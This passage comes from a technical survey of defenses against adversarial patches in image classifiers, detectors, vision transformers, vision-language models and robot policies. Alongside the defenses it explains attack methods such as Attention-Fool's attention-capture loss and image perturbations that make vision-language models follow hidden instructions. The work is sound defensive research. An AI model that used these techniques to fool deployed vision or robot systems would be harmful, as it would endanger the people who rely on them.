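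Z-Mask does this with two soft thresholds, smooth functions that turn low values into numbers near 0 and high values into numbers near 1. The first acts on D and marks a region of interest. Z-Mask then multiplies S by this region and applies the second threshold to the product, which gives a soft mask M with values between 0 and 1. Together the thresholds have only eight parameters, which Rossolini and colleagues fitted on images with patches at known positions. They deliberately made some of these patches less activating, because printed patches tend to activate the network somewhat less than digital ones.

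The last step decides whether to mask at all. Z-Mask computes

d = sum(S ⊙ D ⊙ M) / sum(M)

which is the average strength of the two maps inside the suspected region. If d is above a threshold, Z-Mask blacks out the pixels where M exceeds 0.5, and the network processes the image again. Otherwise the image stays as it was. The version published in 2023 calls the procedure deterministic: the same image always gets the same mask. The network keeps its original weights.

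### Z-Mask on digital and printed patches

Rossolini and colleagues tested three segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and three object detectors on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union, excluding the pixels under the patch. This measure divides the overlap between a class's predicted and true areas by their combined area, then averages over the classes. They scored detection by COCO's mean average precision, which averages over classes and over stricter and looser standards for how closely a predicted box must match the true one.

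The table gives each score without and with Z-Mask, in percent, for the paper's largest patches, which covered 8.6% of the image on Cityscapes. The random patch is noise of the same size.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet (segmentation) | 77.8 / 77.8 | 76.1 / 73.1 | 53.2 / 69.1 |
| BiSeNet (segmentation) | 68.7 / 68.4 | 65.3 / 65.0 | 22.0 / 62.1 |
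| ICNet (segmentation) | 78.5 / 78.5 | 74.6 / 76.8 | 43.0 / 74.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (detection) | 35.7 / 35.7 | 30.8 / 30.1 | 16.4 / 30.0 |
| SSD (detection) | 26.4 / 25.3 | 21.5 / 20.8 | 7.2 / 20.5 |
| RetinaNet (detection) | 35.9 / 35.5 | 30.8 / 30.5 | 28.3 / 30.5 |

The random patch is the right baseline for the last column, because even a perfect mask can't restore what the patch covers. Against that baseline, Z-Mask removes nearly all of the adversarial effect on Faster R-CNN and SSD but leaves a gap of 4 points on DDRNet. The RetinaNet result provides little evidence about the defense, because the attack on it was barely more harmful than noise.

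Z-Mask's advantage is smaller for small patches. Against 100-by-100-pixel patches, Faster R-CNN scored 33.7% undefended, 33.5% with Z-Mask and 35.4% with Local Gradients Smoothing. Z-Mask did better against medium patches, with 30.2% compared with 24.6% for Local Gradients Smoothing.

HyperNeuron, FPDA and Z-Mask all separated patched from clean images perfectly on these standard patches. Z-Mask was therefore no better at detection than the simpler methods, but it also located the patch.

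Photographs of printed patches were harder. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs, each with a printed patch designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. Rossolini and colleagues mixed them with 1,000 clean images from COCO.

| AUC with APRICOT patches | Z-Mask | HyperNeuron | FPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| RetinaNet | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.953 |

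All three methods still detect most patches, and the differences between them are small. However, the clean and patched images come from different collections, so a detector might partly be responding to differences in cameras or scenes. Photographing the APRICOT scenes again without the patches would have been a cleaner test. Rossolini and colleagues also photographed their own patches and used road scenes with a large adversarial poster. They show examples of both in which the mask covers the patch and the network recovers. These examples confirm that masking can work outdoors, but they don't establish how often it does.

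### ScaleCert

Z-Mask judges a suspicious region by how strongly deeper layers respond to it, while *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) covers the region and checks whether the network's prediction changes. *ScaleCert* finds candidates in the first layers by summing all the channels at each location and keeping the locations with the highest totals, called superficial important neurons.

On patched images, the top 200 of these neurons are close together. When Han and colleagues grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm, about 75% of patched images had a single cluster, while more than 75% of clean images had more than three.

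This can be consistent with the finding of Yu and colleagues that a patch's effect is unremarkable in early layers, because ScaleCert uses the positions of the strongest responses, not their absolute size. A patch full of sharp edges can contain most of the top 200 locations without the response at any of them being extreme.

Han and colleagues attribute the crowding to the network's depth. A normal prediction rests on features that many layers build up together, whereas a patch needs strong early responses or its effect will fade before the output. The claim about normal predictions fits their occlusion test, in which covering a small window of important neurons seldom changed the network's prediction on clean images but often restored the correct one on patched images. The claim about patches is less certain, because Rossolini and colleagues observed that random noise also strongly excites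 early layers. Crowding in the first layer may therefore only reflect a busy texture.

ScaleCert turns this into a detector in three stages:

1. Keep the top 10% to 20% of the locations in an early layer and set the others to zero. The network needs some retraining to work with so few.
2. Trace the surviving locations back to the pixels that feed them. Slide a covering window over those pixels only, and classify the image once for each position.
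3. Compare the answers with the original one. If they agree, return the original answer. Raise an alarm if a block of neighbouring windows all lead to the same different answer, or if the majority of windows disagree with the original.

The windows are large enough that several of them completely hide any patch of the assumed size. This makes it possible to prove that if a clean image keeps its correct label under every window, the defense returns either the correct label or an alarm for any patched version of that image. This guarantee is weaker than *PatchGuard*'s, which ensures the correct label.

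Restricting the search makes this practical on ImageNet. Minority Reports, an earlier defense based on the same principle, tries every window position. Against patches covering 2% of the image, it needs 36,481 passes through the network, or about 49 seconds per image on a V100 graphics card. ScaleCert discards most positions and merges overlapping windows, which reduces this to 25 passes and 219 milliseconds.

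| ImageNet, certified detection | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PatchGuard++*, clean accuracy | 61.8% | 61.6% | 61.5% |
| *PatchGuard++*, certified | 36.3% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
| ScaleCert, clean accuracy | 62.8% | 58.5% | 56.4% |
| ScaleCert, certified | 60.4% | 55.4% | 52.8% |

ScaleCert certifies nearly every clean image that it classifies correctly, whereas *PatchGuard++* certifies little more than half of them. This is probably partly because ScaleCert doesn't need small receptive fields and can use a ResNet-50. Minority Reports did slightly better on CIFAR-10, where the images are so small that trying every window takes little compute. It certified 78.1% against patches covering 2.4% of the image, compared with 75.3% for ScaleCert.

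The search can also recover the label, though without a guarantee. On 10,000 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, patches covering 5% of the image cut accuracy to 14.0%. Masking the region that ScaleCert identified raised accuracy to 85.8%.

### DoPa and LanCe

Another way to judge a region is by whether it resembles the class the network predicts. In *DoPa* (2019), Xu, Yu and Chen argue that patches succeed because a network's neurons respond most strongly to patterns with no recognizable meaning. They support this with activation maximization, which starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one neuron's activation. When they constrained the results to look natural, the three images they show contained recognizable objects and had an average activation of 3.5. Without the constraints, the images looked like abstract texture and the average activation was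 110.

Removing a constraint from a search can't lower the best possible result, so an increase was expected. A factor of about 30 is still striking, and it shows how far a patch could raise activations above those that natural-looking images reach. But the figure comes from three pairs of images, made by changing whole pictures, so it shows how strongly a neuron can activate rather than the effect of a typical patch.

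The detector looks for such patterns after an ordinary pass through the network. It adds up the activations at each location of the last convolutional layer, finds the peak, and crops the part of the image that lies there. A Fourier transform of the crop then measures how much coarse and fine detail it contains. Patches usually have more fine detail than natural objects. The detector reduces the result to a grid of ones and zeros and compares it with a reference grid for the predicted class, made from normal images. With A for the set of ones in the crop's grid and B for those in the reference grid, the inconsistency is

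1 − (number of ones in both A and B) / (number of ones in A or B)

and the detector raises an alarm above 0.46. If 80 cells hold a one in at least one of the grids and 50 of them hold a one in both, the inconsistency is 0.375 and the image passes. With only 40 shared cells it is 0.5, and the image fails.

*LanCe* (2019), by the same three researchers, adds a way to recover the correct classification. It replaces each pixel of the suspected patch with the average of its eight neighbours and classifies the repaired image. Xu and colleagues made patches on Inception-V3 and used them against that network as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The detector caught 89% to 91% of the patches. Repairing the images raised accuracy from 9.8% to between 90% and 91.5%.

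Inception-V3 classifies only about 78% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so the reported 90% accuracy after repair implies an easier set of images or a more lenient score. Xu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for images. Without one, the detection rate doesn't show that the method can tell patched images from clean ones, since a detector that flagged everything would catch 100% of patches. They do report a clear gap for their audio version, where natural recordings usually score below 0.1 and adversarial ones above 0.18.

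Comparing activations with a class reference could help avoid mistaking natural detail for a patch. A clean photograph of a honeycomb is full of fine detail, but so is the reference for "honeycomb", so the two could match. The risk of a false detection would be greater for a photograph of a dog on a patterned rug if the strongest activations fell on the rug.

### False alarms and harmless texture

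The defender chooses HyperNeuron's false alarm rate by setting the threshold to flag 5% of clean images per layer. With the setting for patches, clean accuracy fell by only 2.0 points. If the detector did flag 5% of the test images, it flagged fewer than 3% of those that ResNet-50 classified correctly and about 13% of those it got wrong. So false alarms seem to fall mainly on images that the network already misclassifies, and losing those does less harm.

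ScaleCert loses more accuracy to false alarms. Its sparse network classifies 75.0% of clean images correctly when Han and colleagues tune it for 1% patches, but clean accuracy with the detector is 62.8%. The procedure returns either the network's label or an alarm, so the 12.2-point difference must come from alarms on images the network classified correctly, about one in six of them. A plausible cause is an object small enough to fit under the covering window, since hiding it changes the label just as hiding a patch does. After merging, each window for 2% patches was 77 pixels wide and covered 12% of the image. Smaller windows didn't raise clean accuracy, perhaps because the detector then has to check more of them and any of them could change the label.

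Z-Mask seems to rarely black out anything important. On images without a patch, it lowered scores by 0 to 1.1 points, even though COCO has many large, colourful objects. MaskNet, which uses a separately trained network to draw the mask, lowered SSD's score on the same images from 26.4% to 18.0%, though Rossolini and colleagues had trouble training it for that detector.

They explain this result by suggesting that harmless over-activation fades with depth. Heatmaps from RetinaNet and DDRNet support this. In both networks, a patch of random noise lit up the early layer but not the deep one, while an optimized patch lit up both layers, and more strongly the more harmful it was. HyperNeuron's calibration on a third network also favoured the last block for patches. Neither finding explains why harmless over-activation fades, and Rossolini and colleagues leave a formal analysis to future work.

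Z-Mask relies on this fading less than the explanation suggests. Its deep map also includes early layers, partly so that it can find patches that aren't adversarial. For DDRNet, both layers used for the deep map are also used for the shallow one. Z-Mask takes the maximum over early and late layers, which keeps regions that stand out only in an early layer, so it can still mask harmless noise. This is a likely reason DDRNet's score with a random patch dropped from 76.1% to 73.1% when Z-Mask was on. The score ignores the pixels under the patch, so the loss came from the rest of the scene.

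Random noise is also an easy case because later layers were not trained to respond to it. The same may be true of gravel or a brightly patterned carpet, but those layers were trained to respond to objects such as a stop sign in close-up. If fading is what prevents false alarms, it should protect clean images with vivid textures better than images with a single dominant object. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster as a control, and its weak effect suggests that a patch activates the network more than a real object does. But an average false alarm rate over ordinary photographs can hide a much higher rate on the few that most resemble a patch.

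Even a low average false-alarm rate can be too high when patches are rare. HyperNeuron detected 94.9% of large patches with a 5.0% false-alarm rate. If one image in 1,000 carried a patch, those rates would produce about 53 false alarms for every patched image detected. Co and colleagues consider the method fast enough for video at 60 frames per second. At that speed, a 5% false-alarm rate would reject an average of three clean frames per second. Because successive frames look alike, the false alarms would probably come in runs, leaving the system without an answer for as long as the scene causing them stayed in view. The defender can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the method would then miss more patches.

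## Limiting and masking attention in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, an adversarial patch can succeed by raising its own attention weight, so a defense can limit that weight or set it to zero.

### Self-attention with four tokens

An attention layer applies three learned linear maps to each token, which give it a query, a key and a value. The match between the query of token i and the key of token j is the attention logit,

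Zᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of channels in a key. A softmax turns the logits into weights that add up to one, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / [exp(Zᵢ₁) + … + exp(Zᵢₙ)]

outputᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, and adds their combined result to the token's previous vector. ViT, the original vision transformer, and DeiT, a version trained differently, also have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any tile and gathers the information used for the final answer.

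Suppose an image has four tokens, and each token's value is a single number that measures how much the token favors "dog" over "toaster." The three clean tokens have values 3, 3 and 2, and their attention logits are all 0. The patched token has value −3, and the attacker controls its logit.

| Logit of the patched token | Its attention weight | Output (positive means dog) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.25 |
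| 1 | 48% | −0.03 |
| 2 | 71% | −1.36 |
| 5 | 98% | −2.89 |
| 8 | 99.9% | −2.99 |

The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a logit advantage of 5 is enough to give the patch nearly all the weight, even though its value is never larger than the largest clean value.

Each token computes its own attention weights, but if the patched key matches every query, all four outputs become nearly identical and favor toaster after a single layer. The formula doesn't include the distance between tokens, so the patch's influence doesn't fade across the image as it does in a convolution. In a real network, the patch dominates less than in the table because each token also keeps its previous vector.

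### Evidence that patches capture attention

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, attacked DeiT-small with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each filling one of the image's 196 tiles. They optimized each patch for a single image and position, without a target class, and used only images that the network classified correctly. One patched tile changed the answer on 61.5% of the images, and two changed it on 95.4%. Severe natural corruption, such as noise or blur, changed only 1.8% of the answers even when it covered 32 randomly chosen tiles.

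Gu and colleagues explain both results by attention. They traced the attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each tile contributed, and found that the network largely ignored corrupted tiles but attended to adversarial ones. They also found that 2.0% of the input gradient fell inside the patch, about four times the patch's share of the area. The largest gradient in the image lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Most of the gradient still lay outside the patch, so these figures don't show that a patch takes over the whole network.

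Mixer-base offers a more direct comparison because it cuts the image into tiles as a transformer does but has no attention layers. A single patched tile fooled it on 31.4% of the images, about half the rate for DeiT-small. The two networks differ in other ways, so attention may not account for the whole difference. The formula also fits the finding that fooling rates on DeiT-tiny were similar wherever the patch was, even for photographs with the main object in the centre.

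The patch's alignment with the tiles matters much more. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random, so that it could straddle several tiles, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. They also moved finished patches without optimizing them again. On DeiT-tiny, a patch still worked in 29.2% of cases after a 16-pixel shift, which put it exactly on the next tile, but in only 2.5% after a one-pixel shift.

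An attacker can't guarantee that a printed patch will align with the tiles this way. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) removed the requirement by training a generator network to produce the patch instead of optimizing its pixels directly. The resulting universal patch made the model predict a chosen class wherever it was placed, including in physical tests. Larger patches also depend less on alignment. A square covering 5% of a 224 by 224 image is about 50 pixels wide, so it completely covers at least a two-by-two block of tiles at any position.

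### An attack on the attention weights

Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary attacks make poor use of attention. By the product rule, a small change in a token affects the layer's output in two ways:

change in output = (change in weights) × values + weights × (change in values)

In most of the layers they measured, the first term was typically around 20 times smaller than the second. This is because the derivative of a softmax weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. An attack that follows the gradient of the classification loss therefore mostly changes what the patched token contributes and does little to raise its weight.

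They then used random tokens to simulate when one token can capture the attention of all the others. The attacker could change one token and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries had at least 99% of their attention weight on it. A smaller change was enough when the query and key maps had larger weights, the tokens had more channels, or the tokens' average was farther from zero.

The last condition matters because it separates queries and keys into two distant clusters. All the queries then lie in one direction from a key, so moving the key that way brings it closer to all of them, whereas if queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key toward some queries would take it away from others. Trained networks seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, a larger ViT, the matrix that compares queries with keys can stretch a vector by a factor of 61, compared with 0.8 before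 training.

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term to the classification loss that rewards high logits for the patched key. One version averages over all queries, and another uses only the class token's query. They rescale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, then combine the heads and layers with a smooth maximum so that the optimizer can concentrate on the most vulnerable ones.

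The next table shows adversarial accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The 16-by-16-pixel patch filled the top-left tile. All attacks ran for 250 steps with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The last column uses the class-token version.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Classification loss only | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
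| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention term strengthens the attack much more on ViT-B than on DeiT-B. Targeting all queries even weakened the attack on DeiT-B, leaving 19.3% accuracy. Attention capture is thus a general weakness of these networks, but attackers gain more from it in some than in others.

An attack with a badly scaled attention term could make a useless defense look excellent. When Lovisotto and colleagues omitted the rescaling from their all-queries attack, an undefended ViT-B kept 81.6% accuracy, almost its clean accuracy. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also draws attention to the patch, but its loss uses the weights after the softmax, where the gradients are small. With that loss, Lovisotto and colleagues reduced ViT-B to 17.5% accuracy.

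They also attacked DETR, a detector that passes a convolutional feature map through a transformer. They placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image near the top-left corner, to make the detector miss objects elsewhere. For the version built on ResNet-101, mean average precision fell from 54.4% to 31.8% with the classification loss, and to 2.1% with a loss on the first transformer layer's attention alone. The same attention-only attack left the ResNet-50 version at 29.5%. Drawing attention away from objects can be enough to hide most of them, though not in every version of DETR.

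### Smoothing the weights

The defense proposed by Gu and colleagues divides every attention logit by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ/T) / [exp(Zᵢ₁/T) + … + exp(Zᵢₙ/T)]

The table gives the weight of one token among 196 when all the other logits are 0.

| Logit of the patched token | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 22% | 4% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 94% | 22% |

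Smoothing makes it harder for a patch to capture attention, but it doesn't cap the patch's share below 100%. Doubling the temperature doubles the logit that the patch needs for the same weight. Transformers normalize tokens before each attention layer, which limits how large logits can grow, but the large factors that Lovisotto and colleagues measured suggest that a patch can still raise its logits considerably.

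Smoothing reduces attention to useful tokens as well as to patches. If a head gives 94% of its weight to the tile with a dog's face, a temperature of 2 reduces that to 22%, just as it would for a patch. Gu and colleagues argue that smoothing brings the attacked output closer to the clean one. This makes sense when the patch receives nearly all the weight, but where the clean network concentrates its attention, smoothing changes the output even without a patch.

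In their tests, several temperatures made transformers more robust and rarely lowered clean accuracy. The method helped DeiT and LeViT, a hybrid of convolutions and attention. It hardly changed Swin, which computes attention only within local windows, so one token can't draw attention from the whole image anyway.

The attack in these tests maximized only the classification loss. Such attacks largely don't target the attention weights, so the tests probably overstate how well smoothing works. A harder test would add a term that rewards a high logit for the patch after division by T.

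*PatchGuard: Adversarially Robust Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2025), which shares only its name with the masking defense of Xiang and colleagues, offers some independent support for spreading attention. The paper argues that a layer is easier to attack when each token attends to only a few others. It sorts brain scans into five groups by how widely the last layer spreads its attention, and finds that the groups with wider attention are less vulnerable. This is a correlation across images, and scans with widely spread attention may be less vulnerable for other reasons.

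### Robust aggregation inside the layer

*Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (Mu and Wagner, 2021) instead changes how the self-attention layer combines the values. Robust aggregation in convolutional networks has a similar aim, but the attention weights create a new difficulty.

Replacing the layer's weighted average with a weighted median doesn't help when a patch holds more than half the attention weight. The weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights, added in order of value, passes one half. In the four-token example, a patch with a logit of 2 holds 71% of the weight, so the weighted median is the patch's own value, −3. A plain median of the four values would be 2.5 and favour dog, but it would ignore the attention weights, which are meant to give relevant tokens more influence. A robust layer therefore has to limit outlying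 tokens before they dominate the weights, or combine the values in a way that doesn't rely fully on those weights.

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) builds vector median filtering into a transformer while keeping attention. A vector median replaces a vector with whichever of its neighbours has the smallest total distance to the others, so one extreme vector among ordinary ones is discarded. The filter works at several scales and adapts to the region, to suppress corrupted areas while keeping fine detail elsewhere.

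Filtered-ViT reached 79.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and 46.3% on photographs with four simultaneous LaVAN patches, each covering 1% of the image. Several separate patches are hard for defenses that remove one region, but easier for a local median, which needs only a majority of clean vectors in each neighbourhood. A single patch with the same total area could fill a whole neighbourhood and determine its median, so the result for four small patches may not carry over to one large patch.

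### Restricting what a token can draw

Yu and colleagues apply an idea related to feature norm clipping to transformers by restricting token attention, since patches tend to lengthen tokens in the shallow layers. In terms of length and direction, the attention logit is

Zᵢⱼ = |qᵢ| · |kⱼ| · cos θ / √d

where θ is the angle between the query and the key. Limiting |kⱼ| limits the logit, but it leaves the angle free. Suppose queries and keys have length 8 and 64 channels. A key at right angles to a query has a logit of 0. Turning it until the cosine is 0.9, without lengthening it, raises the logit to 7.2, which is enough for 87% of the weight among 196 tokens. Halving the maximum key length would cut that to 16%. A limit on length alone therefore has to be tight to stop a patch that turns its key toward the queries, as Attention-Fool does.

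A defender could limit the attention weight directly, which covers both length and direction. The effect depends heavily on where the defender applies the limit. For example, in the row of the four-token table with a logit of 5, the patch has 98.0% of the weight and each clean token has 0.66%.

- Capping weights at 10% after the softmax and rescaling them to add up to one returns 83% to the patch, because the softmax has already shrunk the clean weights.
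- Capping at 10% without rescaling shrinks the output from −2.89 to −0.25. The patch does little harm in that layer, but the clean tokens contribute almost nothing either.
- Capping the logit at 0.5 before the softmax leaves the patch 35% of the weight, and the output favours dog by 0.66.

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) applies two such restrictions to segmentation. Max Attention Suppression reduces the strongest attention, and Random Attention Dropout removes some attention at random. Both aim to stop a patch from changing the labels of distant pixels. The paper reports better robustness against several attacks in several settings. This approach suits segmentation because one small region of a scene, such as a street, should not usually determine the label of every other pixel. It is less suited to image classification, where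 the class token may need to attend strongly to one small object.

Restricting where tokens can attend is also a partial defense. In deformable attention, each token looks at only a few positions, which the network chooses for each image. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* finds that attacks designed for ordinary transformers don't transfer to these networks. However, a dedicated attack with two patches succeeds by manipulating the choice of positions. As *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes it, a source patch redirects nearby tokens toward a second patch that carries the adversarial content.

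### Masking suspicious tokens

Masking sets a token's logit to minus infinity, so its weight becomes exactly zero and the softmax divides all the weight among the other tokens. In the four-token example, the output becomes 2.67, the average of the three clean values, however high the patch's logit was.

The mask has to act early because a single attention layer without it mixes some information from the patch into the clean tokens, and removing the patched token later doesn't take that information out. A defense that needs deep layers to find the patch must run the network again with the mask in place from the start.

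In *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied attention-based patches that cover 1% to 3% of the image and can lower accuracy to 0%. They observed that these patches are active in only a few layers and then take little part in updating attention. Their detector based on this behaviour correctly identified more than 95% of the patches.

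The few active layers give a defender a recognizable pattern, but an attacker may be able to choose those layers. Lovisotto and colleagues aimed the attention term at one layer of ViT-B at a time. Aiming only at the first layer left 0.0% accuracy, and aiming only at the last of the 12 left 1.0%. The attack was much weaker when aimed only at the second layer, which left 39.1%. A defense that monitors only certain layers would have to withstand attacks aimed at the others.

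*STRAP-ViT* separates suspect tokens and randomly transforms them instead of deleting them. Random changes should disturb a finely optimized patch more than they disturb ordinary content. But an attacker can average over random transformations when optimizing a patch, just as Brown and colleagues averaged over angles and scales.

Wrongly masking a few background tiles probably changes few answers. When Gu and colleagues severely corrupted 32 of an image's 196 tiles, only 1.8% of DeiT-small's answers changed. They chose the tiles at random, though, while a defense masks the ones with the most attention or the longest vectors, and some of those may matter more to the answer.

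### Vision-language models and robots

A vision-language model passes image tokens to a language model, which answers in text. An attacker can perturb the image so that the model follows a hidden instruction. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) finds that these attacks depend on a small share of the image tokens. It proposes Gradient-guided Token Masking, which computes how strongly each image token affects the length of the model's internal vectors and masks the tokens with the strongest effect. This takes one forward and one backward pass and no retraining.

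The ranking uses internal vectors because one based on output probabilities can fail when the attack has aligned the tokens with the attacker's goal. The paper reports much lower attack success rates with little loss on ordinary tasks. It leaves attacks adapted to the defense for future work. It also tests perturbations rather than the small unrestricted patches of Brown and colleagues, so its results are only limited evidence about printed patches.

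Robots offer a second source of evidence. A vision-language-action model converts camera images and an instruction into movements, and the robot's own sensors report where its arm is. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the two. If the camera view disagrees with the sensors, the defense proceeds in four steps:

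1. Compute which parts of the image contribute most to the disagreement, averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.
2. Exclude the region where the sensors place the robot, since the real arm also affects the comparison strongly.
3. Rank the remaining image tokens and mask the highest.
4. Recompute the disagreement and mask further tokens as needed.

The masks apply in every attention layer of the visual encoders, so the suspect tokens can't pass their content to others. This check doesn't depend on the patched token's norm or how much attention it receives, so a patch with ordinary activations could still trigger it. A patch stuck to the robot's own arm could escape the check because it would fall inside the excluded region. The paper is about transferable attacks, which are made on one model and used on another. An attacker with full access could also try to keep the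 disagreement low while optimizing the patch.

### High-norm tokens in clean images

Transformers also produce a few tokens with very large norms on unattacked images. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found these tokens mostly in background areas with little information. They concluded that the network reuses them for internal computations. A defense that shrinks or masks these tokens may therefore remove something the network needs.

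A clipping rule like FNC's would cut healthy background tokens in every image where their norms are far above the mean. Suppose 192 tokens have norm 10 and four healthy background tokens have norm 100. The mean is 11.8, so clipping at 1.1 times the mean would reduce the four healthy tokens to 13. A patch token with a norm of 50 would stand out less than those four did before clipping.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which examines several architectures, counts a token as an outlier if its norm is in the top 2% for that model. This cutoff marks about four of the 196 tokens in an average image, so a norm threshold can easily flag roughly as many tokens in a clean image as a real patch covering 2% of the image would occupy. The cutoff is a way to study outliers and doesn't show that every marked token is important.

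Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how vision transformers often put much of it on uniform background tiles. Masking the most heavily attended token could therefore remove a harmless sink and leave the adversarial patch in place. The survey also discusses massive activations, which are extreme values in a few channels. These values stay largely constant from image to image, and one line of work regards them as indispensable bias terms.

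Darcet and colleagues fix irregular feature maps by adding registers, extra tokens that belong to no tile, and retraining the network. The internal computations move to the registers, and the long tokens disappear from the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar result without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long tokens. Both methods should make a norm threshold on image tokens safer to use, because long image tokens would then be unusual. An attacker can't paste pixels over a register, but the tokens under a patch can still influence it through attention.

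*Robustness Tokens* (2025) compared clean and adversarial images and found that attacks seem to exploit massive activations in larger models. It then added tokens to make the network more robust. In DINOv2, a model trained without labels, the tokens returned the activations on adversarial images to normal levels. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the activations seemed to increase instead, although the gap between clean and adversarial images narrowed in both models. The difference from the clean pattern may therefore matter more than the size of the activations.

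A defender could record which channels carry massive activations on clean images and exempt them from the cap. The survey found that these values are nearly constant, which suggests that the record would be stable. The exempt channels would still need their own limit near the usual clean value, or a patch could put all its excess activation into them.

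## Removing specific learned features instead of capping size

A cap acts only on long feature vectors and keeps their direction. A defense can instead subtract one chosen direction from a vector, whatever the vector's length. With d a direction of length 1 and λ the strength of the removal,

f′ = f − λ(f · d)d

At λ = 1, nothing of f remains along d, and everything at right angles to d stays the same.

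Suppose a patched location has two channels whose activations, (x, y), add x + y points to the score for "toaster". The rest of the image puts "dog" ahead by 6 points. One defense caps the length of the vector (x, y) at 5. The other removes the second channel because earlier patches used it.

| Patched vector | Push with no defense | Push with the cap | Push with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7, toaster | 7, toaster | 3, dog |
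| (12, 0) | 12, toaster | 5, dog | 12, toaster |

The first vector is exactly 5 long, so the cap doesn't change it. The second is far longer than the cap allows but doesn't use the removed channel. Applying both defenses would stop every patch in this example, since at most 5 points could remain. But if a third channel also pushed towards toaster, the vector (3.5, 0, 3.5) would pass both defenses and push by 7, because it is just under 5 long and doesn't use the removed channel. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of channels, so removal depends on the defender knowing which directions an attack will use.

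### Repairing the most exposed channels

Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, chose which features to treat from the network's weights alone. They worked on universal perturbations that slightly change the whole image. If no input value changes by more than ε, then for any filter

largest change in its channel ≤ ε · (sum of the absolute values of its weights)

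The worst case occurs when the sign of every input change matches the sign of its weight. A filter with weights 0.5, −0.5 and 1 can then turn input changes of size 10 into an output change of 20. Filters with large weights are therefore the most exposed.

To test this ranking, Borkar and colleagues removed the perturbation's effect from the most exposed half of the channels in the first layer. VGG-16's accuracy on 1,000 perturbed training images rose from 25% to 67%, close to its 69% on the clean versions. A real defender can't do this directly, because it requires the clean activations.

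The defense trains small blocks of four convolutional layers to turn disturbed channels into usable ones. It adds a block at up to six of the network's layers, where each block changes half of the channels, and it leaves the other half and all the original weights unchanged. On ImageNet, ResNet-152's accuracy under attack rose from 27.0% to 76.1%, compared with 79% for the undefended network on clean images.

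Borkar and colleagues also attacked the defense by optimizing new perturbations through the added blocks. After extra training on such perturbations, the defended CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, changed its prediction on at most 42% of images, compared with 90% for the undefended network.

These results may not carry over to patches. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, while a patch can change one by up to 255. That makes the bound for a filter under the patch about 25 times as high, and the blocks were trained to repair only faint disturbances.

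### A patch feature inside a robot's policy

Weights show which channels can carry a large disturbance, but not which ones a particular patch uses. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, looked for the second kind of information in two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and SmolVLA. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a dictionary of directions:

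h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a learned feature's direction, and zⱼ is that feature's activation. All but a few activations are zero: the autoencoder keeps 12 for π0.5 and 6 for SmolVLA. The defense has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder for each candidate layer on runs without a patch, using the average of all the token vectors at each moment.
2. Switch a patch on and off during ten further runs, and correlate each feature's activation with the patch's presence. Choose the feature whose correlation exceeds 0.6 in the most runs.
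3. Train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the averaged activations, to estimate the probability that a patch is in view. Set its threshold so that it fires on at most 2% of clean frames.
4. Whenever the probe fires, subtract the chosen feature from every token.

For token r, the subtraction is

h′ᵣ = hᵣ − g · λ · z · d

where g is 1 if the probe fires and 0 otherwise. Because z comes from the average over tokens, every token loses the same amount. If one token in ten carried 10 units of the direction and the others none, z would be about 1. Full removal would then leave 9 units in the first token and push the others to −1. The average would be right, but every single token would be wrong.

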